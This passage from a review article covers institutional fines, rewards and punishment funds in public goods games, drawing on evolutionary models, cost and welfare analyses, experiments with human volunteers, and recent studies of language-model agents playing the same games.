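where v_i is the expected number of time steps with i cooperators in a population of M, and the sum runs from i = 1 to M − 1. The calculation gives equal weight to starting with a lone cooperator among defectors and a lone defector among cooperators.

The constraint is that cooperation must prevail for at least a share ω of the time in the long run, which requires

β ≥ d + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((M − 1)s).

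Let d be a defector's payoff advantage in the finite population and s the strength of imitation. For a whole-group game with M = 50, n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, d is about 0.45. The table gives the smallest fine that meets each of two targets.

| Strength of imitation, s | Fine for 70% cooperation | Fine for 99% cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

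A fine barely above d is enough for almost permanent cooperation if people respond strongly to differences in income, but if they copy others almost at random, even a modest improvement in cooperation requires a much larger fine.

The smallest sufficient fine is not always the cheapest, though. Duong and Han's main theorem shows that below a critical strength of imitation, the expected cost never falls as the fine rises, so the institution should choose the smallest fine that meets its target. Above that strength, the cost rises, falls and then rises again, so the institution has to compare the cost of the smallest sufficient fine with the cost at the local minimum. Duong and Han prove this for populations up to a certain size and report numerical checks for 100 players.

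In the example with s = 10, Duong and Han's cost function gives about 5,000 for a fine of 0.45 and 4,100 for a fine of 0.61. The larger fine is cheaper because it settles the outcome sooner. With a fine close to d, cooperators and defectors earn nearly the same, so the population drifts back and forth while the institution keeps fining defectors. Duong and Han also show that below the critical strength of imitation, punishment costs less than reward if the target is above 50% cooperation, and more if the target is below 50%.

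Their cost function covers only periods when both strategies are present. It leaves out the cost of fining a population made up entirely of defectors and the cost of keeping an institution ready when everyone cooperates. The fee in the opening example consists entirely of this second cost, so the two approaches can lead to different policies.

Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, let the institution save money by stepping in only when defection is widespread. It fines defectors, or rewards cooperators, only while the population contains at most t cooperators. The fine then has to be at least

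β ≥ [(M − 1)d + ln(ω/(1 − ω))/s] / t.

With M = 50, s = 1 and a target of 70%, the necessary fine is 0.47 if the institution always acts, 0.91 if it stops above 25 cooperators and 2.3 if it stops above ten. An institution that stops at a lower number of cooperators fines people in fewer situations but has to fine them more heavily.

The theorem in this study covers only rewards with t = 1, where the institution rewards only a lone cooperator. The cost then always rises with the size of the reward, so the smallest sufficient reward is the cheapest. But when imitation is very strong and the reward exceeds d, the expected cost grows without limit. The reward helps one cooperator become two, the institution stops paying, one of the two returns to defection, and the institution starts paying again. Fines would create the same loop, since they change the payoff gap in the same way. For punishment,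 Duong and colleagues provide only numerical results, for populations of three and four, in which the cost rises with the fine whenever the institution stops early.

All these formulas require a defector's advantage to stay the same however many people cooperate. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025) extends the cost analysis to general two-player games and to the collective risk game, a standard model of climate action.

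### Fines that follow the level of defection

Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, show that punishing harder when defection spreads and relaxing when it declines can produce endless swings. In their two-player game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. Without punishment, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 0.6. Punishment takes away up to the whole 2, and a share η of the fine goes to the exploited cooperator. In the example below, punishment gradually intensifies while defectors are in the majority and eases while they are in the minority.

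| Share of the fine paid as compensation, η | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Everyone defects despite maximum punishment |
| 0.4 | Cooperation and punishment rise and fall repeatedly |
| 0.6 | They also cycle, with swings that depend on the starting point |
| 0.8 | Half the population cooperates, with punishment at 44% of its maximum |

Full cooperation is never stable here, because punishment fades when nobody defects, and defecting then yields a payoff of 2 instead of 1. With little compensation, the population cycles because cooperators gain more relative to defectors as cooperators become more common, so any shift in their numbers reinforces itself before punishment can adjust. With generous compensation, the population settles because cooperators benefit most when they meet many defectors, which counteracts the shift.

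A fixed budget for fines has the same weakness, since the expected fine grows with the share of cooperators. Suppose an authority gradually raises its budget when cooperation is below 90% and gradually cuts it when cooperation is above that level. Under the replicator equation, the population cannot settle at 90%. If cooperation falls slightly, more defectors share the fines and each pays less, so cooperation keeps falling until the budget has risen enough to reverse the decline. Cooperation then rises past 90%. The same rule works with rewards, because each cooperator receives more when there are fewer of them.

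The swings come from the delay. If the budget depends directly on the current share of cooperators, as in Wang and colleagues' formula, the population moves steadily towards its target. But an authority that has to detect defection, raise money and hire staff can't respond immediately. A changing environment can also produce cycles. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) combines feedback between players and their environment with rewards and punishments that depend on the current state. For some parameter values, the population follows a regular cycle.

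Punishing harder where defection is rare may work better than punishing harder where it is common. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) tests peer punishers on a lattice with groups of five. These punishers double both the fine and their own cost in any group with at least three contributors. At r = 2.5 and a basic cost of 0.4 per punishment, they eliminate defectors once the basic fine reaches about 0.46. Across the values tested, the necessary fine is 10 to 20% lower than when punishers escalate in groups with fewer than three contributors. Escalating in the more cooperative groups keeps punishers' costs down where defectors dominate and concentrates punishment at the edges of cooperative areas, where it can win over new contributors.

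The saving is smaller than it looks because the comparison uses the basic fine. Where contributors are in the majority, each of these punishers spends 0.8 to fine a defector 0.92. The experiment shows the value of choosing where to punish severely, but it does not show that mild fines are enough.

*The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* (Ohdaira, 2022) adjusts the upkeep fee instead of the fine. Pool punishers pay 0.3 into the fund only when they earn less than their neighbours on average, and they are more likely to pay when the gap is larger. In simulations of 1,000 players on a ring, cooperators almost entirely displace ordinary pool punishers, but punishers outnumber cooperators under the new rule. Average income is about the same as under peer punishment. However, if everyone contributes and earns the same, nobody pays the fee, so payments no longer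 show who supports punishment.

### When more cooperation means less income

The cheapest way to reach a given level of cooperation may still not be worthwhile. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, argue that institutions should maximise welfare, meaning the players' total income minus what the institution spends. They study a prisoner's dilemma among 50 players in which mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays nothing, and a defector earns 2 from a cooperator, who loses 1. Punishment produces positive welfare only if each 1 the institution spends takes more than 2 from a defector. When each 1 spent takes 3, welfare peaks at a fine of about 1.6, with about 80% of players cooperating. Heavier fines increase cooperation but reduce welfare. Rewards produce positive welfare under a much wider range of conditions.

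The welfare peak under punishment is hard to reconcile with the payoffs. If a share x of players cooperates, average income before fines is x, and a fine of β reduces welfare by (1 − x)β(1 + 1/3) per player, including the institution's spending. At 80% cooperation and a fine of 1.6, welfare is about 0.37. A fine of 3 that kept cooperation at 99% would give 0.95, because few players would be fined. The printed welfare formula divides players' income, but not the institution's spending, by the population size, so the results may give that spending too much weight.

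Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of fines in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*. They prove that the fine that maximises their measure of welfare is either zero or, when imitation is strong, close to the level at which cooperators and defectors earn the same. A fine above zero usually maximises welfare only if the benefit of cooperation is exceptionally large compared with its cost, as in their example, where it is 25 times the cost.

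The measure adds up welfare only while the population contains both strategies, so it ignores everything people earn after cooperation has taken over. In the public goods game with M = 50, n = 5 and r = 3, and with very strong imitation, a fine just above d scores about 23% lower than no fine. Yet this fine would lead to cooperation almost all the time, and without it almost everyone would defect. The theorem is useful for judging welfare during a transition, but it is a poor guide to whether a lasting institution is worth having.

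Cooperation and welfare do conflict when an institution has a standing cost and defectors keep reappearing. The table again uses the others-only game with n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, in which everyone pays a fee of I. For each rate of random switching, it compares the budget that gives the highest average income with a budget of 1.

| Rate of random switching, μ | Budget, I | Cooperators | Average income |
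|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 98% | 1.68 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 95% | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 98.7% | 0.91 |

At μ = 0.01, the larger budget prevents most of the remaining defection but costs players 0.69 each. Most of that cost is the fee, so refunding unused fees would again remove most of the conflict.

The budget that maximises income also leaves cooperation more vulnerable to disturbances than a larger budget would. At I = 0.27 and μ = 0.01, cooperation collapses if a disturbance pushes it below about 87%. A budget of 0.5 would lower that threshold to about 52% and still leave an average income of nearly 1.5. The added stability could justify the larger budget for a community that expects occasional shocks.

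## Experiments with people and with language models

Experiments in which volunteers play for money can test whether people adopt an institution and whether they do so by copying high earners, as the models assume. Most players in these experiments contribute from the first round, so the results are better evidence of how punishment maintains cooperation than of how cooperation starts among defectors.

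### The first experiments

In Yamagishi's 1986 experiment, 48 groups of four played a public goods game in which members could also pay into a fund that fined low contributors. *Sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kamijo, Nihonsugi and colleagues, 2011) lists it among the early studies in which contributions rose markedly once players could punish. Yamagishi's players had no other way to punish, so the experiment showed that people will pay for an institution but did not test whether they prefer it to peer punishment.

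In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose between two groups in every round. In one group, members could spend a token to take 3 tokens from another member or to give another member 1. The other group had no sanctions. Twelve players at a time played 30 rounds, and each player had 20 tokens per round to contribute or keep, with r set to 1.6. According to *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015), most players first chose the group without sanctions but switched after a few rounds, apparently because they saw that the other group earned more. By the end, about 93% had joined the group with sanctions, where contributions were close to the maximum.

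The "institution" in this experiment was a group whose members could punish one another. It had no fund and no upkeep fee, so the result is evidence for peer punishment. The experiment does show that people will move to a group with punishment after seeing how its members do.

### Paying for a police force

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski designed *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* to test the predictions of Sigmund and colleagues. Volunteers in fixed groups of five could sit out a round for a guaranteed €0.40, or play a whole-group game with a contribution of c = €0.50 and a multiplication factor of r = 3.1. A peer punisher spent €0.50 to take €1.00 from each defector. A pool punisher paid €0.50 to the "police" before seeing what others contributed, and each offender then lost €1.00 for every person who had paid.

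The main game followed two practice games and lasted 25 rounds, with second-order fines from round 11. Six groups could use only peer punishment, six could use only pool punishment, and eight could use both.

| Punishment available | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peer only | Most players are peer punishers, with or without second-order fines | Second-order fines made no significant difference; a majority punished in 27% of the last ten rounds |
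| Pool only | Players pay only if there are second-order fines | Few paid before round 11; a majority paid in 83% of the last ten rounds |
| Both, no second-order fines | Peer punishment is more common | Pool punishment was slightly more common |
| Both, with second-order fines | Pool punishment takes over | A majority paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared |

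In line with the main prediction, pool punishment won when both systems were available and the police fined non-payers. The prediction for both systems without second-order fines failed, but the counts are biased toward pool punishment because willing peer punishers can be identified only when another player defects. The same problem makes the 27% figure for peer punishment hard to interpret.

A contributor who refused to pay for the police saved €0.50 but lost €1.00 for each member who did pay. Paying was therefore the better choice for anyone who expected at least one other member to pay.

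Paying was also expensive. If all five members contribute and pay, each earns 0.5 × 3.1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = €0.55, compared with €1.05 under full cooperation without punishment. Average income under pool punishment with second-order fines was about €0.51, while the highest average in the experiment was €0.79. The volunteers thus ended up in the stable but costly state that the theory predicts.

The main weakness is that second-order fines always came last, after players had spent ten rounds learning the game, so some of the change may be due to experience. The comparison between the two systems also uses only eight groups.

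### Choosing between a fund and peer punishment

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of order by giving different groups different rules from the start. They divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14 for 50 rounds of the others-only game, with c = 1 and r = 3. Before each round, every player chose a game without punishment, a game with peer punishment, a game with a punishment fund, or a payoff of 0.5 for staying out. Players who chose the same game played it together.

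The fee for the fund was 0.5, and the fine was 1 for each person who paid the fee. Peer punishers paid 0.5 for each defector, and each defector lost 1 per punisher. In nine groups the fund fined only defectors, and in the other nine it also fined contributors who did not pay the fee.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fund fines only defectors: chose peer punishment | 56% | 48% |
| Fund fines only defectors: chose the fund | 31% | 19% |
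| Fund also fines non-payers: chose peer punishment | 55% | 33% |
| Fund also fines non-payers: chose the fund | 36% | 63% |

Players began with similar preferences with or without second-order fines, but most of those who could join a fund with these fines eventually did. Six of the nine groups with second-order fines settled on the fund, and three settled on peer punishment. Of the nine groups without them, none settled on the fund, three settled on peer punishment, and six never settled.

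Players contributed in 88% of decisions when the fund fined players who did not pay into it (second-order fines), and in 49% when it did not. Players who chose to join the fund's game paid into the fund in 3,155 of 3,174 cases with second-order fines, but in only 54 of 1,149 cases without them.

Players' switches support the assumption that people copy successful strategies. About 71% of switches were to a strategy that had just earned more, and players whose strategy was already the best kept it 86% of the time. But the design encouraged copying, because after each round the screen showed what every strategy had earned, and players had 15 seconds to choose again.

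The theory was less accurate about how people behaved within these games. It predicts that peer punishers will be in the majority most of the time if the fund fines only defectors. Under that rule, players chose the peer-punishment game in 56% of decisions, but only 12% of their decisions in that game were to punish, or about 7% of all decisions. A shortage of defectors cannot fully explain why punishment was so rare, since about a quarter of decisions in that game were to contribute nothing.

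The experiment also differed from the model in how the fund took over. In the model, pool punishers take over only after peer punishment has collapsed and people have left the game. In the experiment, the fund overtook peer punishment within 20 rounds, and players stayed out in only 0.4% of decisions under the rule that favoured the fund.

One reason is that people who disliked the fund could join another game, where it could not fine them. Those who joined the fund's game therefore accepted second-order fines as a condition of entry, and could expect nearly everyone else in it to contribute. They earned 1.46 on average, almost the same as the 1.49 in the peer-punishment game. Full cooperation under peer punishment would have paid 2, so the fund's fee cost its members little compared with what defection cost players in the other game.

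### Voting for second-order fines

Players in these experiments had a fund with second-order fines but could not choose a cheaper kind of fund instead. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) offered this choice in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*. The police in one community fined only defectors, while those in the other also fined people who did not pay the tax that financed the police.

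When players could move between communities at any time, they tended to prefer the one that did not punish tax evaders. The Max Planck Society's *Democracy pays* reports that almost nobody paid the tax and that contributions to the public good then fell. When players had to vote once for all rounds and accept the majority's decision, they chose to punish tax evaders and ended up better off.

The payoffs in Sigmund and colleagues' model help explain the difference. Someone who can move alone compares the 1.3 that a pool punisher earns with the 2 available where others contribute and nobody has to pay. A voter decides for everybody, so they compare the 1.3 with the 0 that people earn after a fund without second-order fines collapses.

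The result fits the prediction that a fund without second-order fines will fail. It also exposes a gap in the theory, because most models assume that second-order fines exist from the start, but people in this experiment did not choose them when they were free to move. A binding vote can introduce these fines if someone can organise the vote and enforce its result. The experiment does not show whether voters would keep the fines if they could reconsider them later, or whether they would prefer peer punishment to either kind of police.

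### When voters can choose peer punishment

In *Self-organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), fixed groups of five played 24 rounds and voted several times between two of three systems: no sanctions, peer punishment (which the paper calls informal sanctions), and a formal scheme with set fines. Groups chose peer punishment surprisingly often and used it well, and the cost of the formal scheme influenced how they voted.

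In *State or nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2015) also let voters set the terms of the formal scheme. Formal sanctions were popular and efficient when they carried no fixed charge, but peer punishment was more popular and more efficient when there was one.

This result differs from the experiments in which the fund won because people chose by voting instead of by imitating others. Imitation can favour a system that makes the group poorer, but voters choose for the whole group and can avoid a fee they would have to pay even when everyone contributes.

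These experiments may also make peer punishment look better than it would be elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues point out that neither their design nor the others that compare the two systems let punished players retaliate. This removes a cost of peer punishment but leaves the institution's fee in place.

### Who holds the power to punish

Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, studied authority among people who already worked together. Their participants were 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives, according to F1000's blog post about the study, *Legitimate authority?* (2011). A single monitor could punish low contributors. In some groups the farmers elected the monitor, and in others a lottery picked one.

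In a companion article, *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri report that central sanctions by a monitor from inside the community raised cooperation among farmers, and that the effect was larger when the farmers had elected the monitor. The sample is a strength, as most of the other experiments used students. But an election also changes who becomes the monitor. Elected monitors may be more respected or better at punishing, so the vote itself may not account for the whole difference. The farmers also did not have to pay to set up the institution, so the study does not test whether people would fund it.

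Voting can affect contributions even when players choose a rule rather than a person. Kamijo and colleagues describe an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which players who chose a central fine by referendum contributed more, although the fine was too small to make contributing worthwhile. One explanation is that players learn from a vote in favour that most of the others want to cooperate.

*Inherited Institutions* (2019) is consistent with this explanation. In the first generation, players cooperated more under an institution their group had chosen by majority vote than under the same institution imposed at random. A second generation inherited these institutions, knowing how they had come about but not how well earlier players had cooperated. These players cooperated no more under institutions that had been chosen by vote. The gain from a vote may therefore fade as new members replace the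 voters.

*Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which punishment by peers was more effective than punishment by a central authority. It adds that the central authority is more effective if group members elect it. The review *Punishment* reports that punishment promotes cooperation better when group members decide on it by consensus.

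A group can also create a central authority without an election. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which players could give someone else their power to punish. Ordinary peer punishment failed to stop free riding, but groups whose members could transfer this power sustained cooperation. Cooperators who did not want to punish gave their power to people who did. This is another way around the second-order problem, because these cooperators support punishment without carrying it out. They have to trust the recipient not to misuse the power.

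Two experiments suggest that much of an institution's advantage depends on knowing exactly who defected, which most models assume it does. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* studied groups in which players had unreliable information about what others contributed. With a single punisher, the punishment of cooperators disappeared, but cooperation did not increase. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let players move between groups with and without a central authority, and varied how well they could see contributions. In theory, players should choose the central authority unless contributions are very hard to observe, but in the experiment its success also depended on whether it spared them antisocial punishment.

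### Fines that are too small

Kamijo and colleagues tested the rule that a fine must exceed what a defector saves. They had 184 students in Tokyo play in groups of four for 15 rounds, with 24 points each per round. Every point contributed returned 0.35 to each member, so withholding a point saved 0.65. A central institution required a minimum contribution and fined those who gave less a fixed 12 points. In half of the treatments it fined everyone who fell short, and in the other half only the lowest contributor (or all who tied for lowest). Players paid nothing to maintain the institution.

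| Required contribution | Saved by giving nothing | Average contribution, all offenders fined | Average contribution, only the worst fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| 18 | 11.7 | 15.9 | 12.4 |
| 24 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 14.6 |

When the rule covered all offenders, the fine of 12 was large enough for the first two requirements but too small for the third. Contributions collapsed under the third, as the theory predicts, and players incurred 330 fines in 420 decisions. They earned 17.2 points on average, less than the 24 they would have kept with no public good and no fines, so an institution with fines that are too small can be worse than having no institution.

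The results under the middle requirement show that barely exceeding the threshold is risky. The fine was only 0.3 above the saving, contributions fell over time, and only four of the eight groups kept contributing the required amount. Towards the end, players earned more under the lower requirement, where the margin was 4.2. The theory predicts full compliance in both cases, but people appear to need a clearer incentive.

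When the fine was too small, fining only the worst offender more than doubled average contributions compared with fining everyone who fell short, and it reduced the number of fines from 330 to 102. A player could avoid the fine by giving a little more than the lowest contributor, without giving all 24 points. The rule resembles the old Navy's threat against the slowest sailor, except that players can compete to avoid last place by choosing how many points to contribute. With only seven or eight groups in each treatment, the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

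Mekvabishvili (2023), in *Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas*, varied the probability of a fine instead. Students in Georgia played in groups of four with 20 points each per round. Withholding a point from the public good gained a player 0.625 points, and the fine was 2 points for every point withheld. The computer inspected each player with a probability of 90%. It then fined offenders with a probability of 90% under the strong institution and 10% under the weak one. After ten rounds the fines ended without warning, and the groups played ten more rounds.

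| | Expected fine per point withheld | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Average contribution, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong institution | 1.62 | 18.5 | 8.6 |
| Weak institution | 0.18 | 16.4 | 9.3 |
| No institution | 0 | 14.1 | Not played |

The weak institution raised contributions even though its expected fine was less than a third of what a player saved. But its effect faded after the fourth round, while contributions under the strong institution rose towards the maximum.

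The weak institution never fined anyone, although an average contribution of 16.4 over 650 decisions means that players fell short at least 117 times. If the computer drew each player's fine independently at the stated rate, the chance of no fines was about 1 in 60,000. Either the draws worked differently or the fines did not operate as described. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of inspection and a threat that was never carried out, rather than the effect of rare fines.

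Mekvabishvili concludes that both institutions weakened people's own motivation to cooperate, because contributions fell below those of players who had never faced fines. The review *Understanding sustainable cooperation* argues more generally that cooperation based on formal monitoring breaks down as soon as the monitoring weakens. But the players without an institution played only ten rounds, which are compared with rounds 11 to 20 of the other groups. Contributions usually decline with repetition, so this comparison probably exaggerates the damage. The drop itself is clear, and it agrees with the theory that an institution has to remain in place even when few people are left to punish.

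### Language models in the same games

Researchers have also had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment for seven agents, all running the same model, over 15 rounds. The agents had the same choice between groups and the same peer sanctions as the people in the original experiment.

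| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The human average probably covers only the group with sanctions, since most people started in the group without them. Even so, some models contributed about as much as people did. They did so by giving rewards, whereas people mostly used punishment.

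Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, cooperate less than conventional ones. The o1-mini agents often wrote that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. But o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 and then 12.6 as its reasoning effort increased, although the last figure comes from a single run. The difference between models may therefore come more from how developers trained them than from reasoning itself.

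In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared language models with published data from people who played in groups of four for ten rounds. Players could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member. Among people, this option raised the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, it lowered the average by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

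The models had less room to improve, because without punishment they still contributed between 8 and 15.6 tokens in the final round. That could explain a smaller increase in contributions but not a decrease. A more likely reason for the decrease is that models at three of the six sizes punished high contributors more than low ones. The largest model punished low contributors more, but its contributions still fell slightly. These results come from one family of models, and Teo warns that the pattern of who punished whom was unstable.

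Neither study included an institution that punishes on behalf of the group. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, came closer by giving one of five agents, the manager, a budget for punishments and rewards. Over 20 rounds, Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of decisions without a manager and in 100% with one. However, in that comparison, only the agents with a manager could exchange messages. In a separate test, messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95%, so the manager may have added little.

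Groups that mixed different models give a fairer comparison, because their members could exchange messages whether or not there was a manager. Removing the manager lowered the cooperation rate by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen Plus, which contributed nothing when it played only with copies of itself. The rate barely changed in the one mix without Qwen Plus. However, the data are noisy. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 96% of decisions in one experiment and 55.5% in another under the same conditions.

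Experiments like these can show how particular models behave under particular instructions, which matters to anyone who wants several models to work together. The results go out of date quickly, and developers have already replaced most of the models in these studies. Researchers can also use such agents to test a design cheaply before recruiting volunteers, but not to estimate how large a fine people need or whether people would pay for an institution. In Teo's comparison, people without punishment cut their contributions by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Punishment in the human experiments works largely by stopping that decline, so researchers cannot learn what would stop it by studying agents that do not show it.
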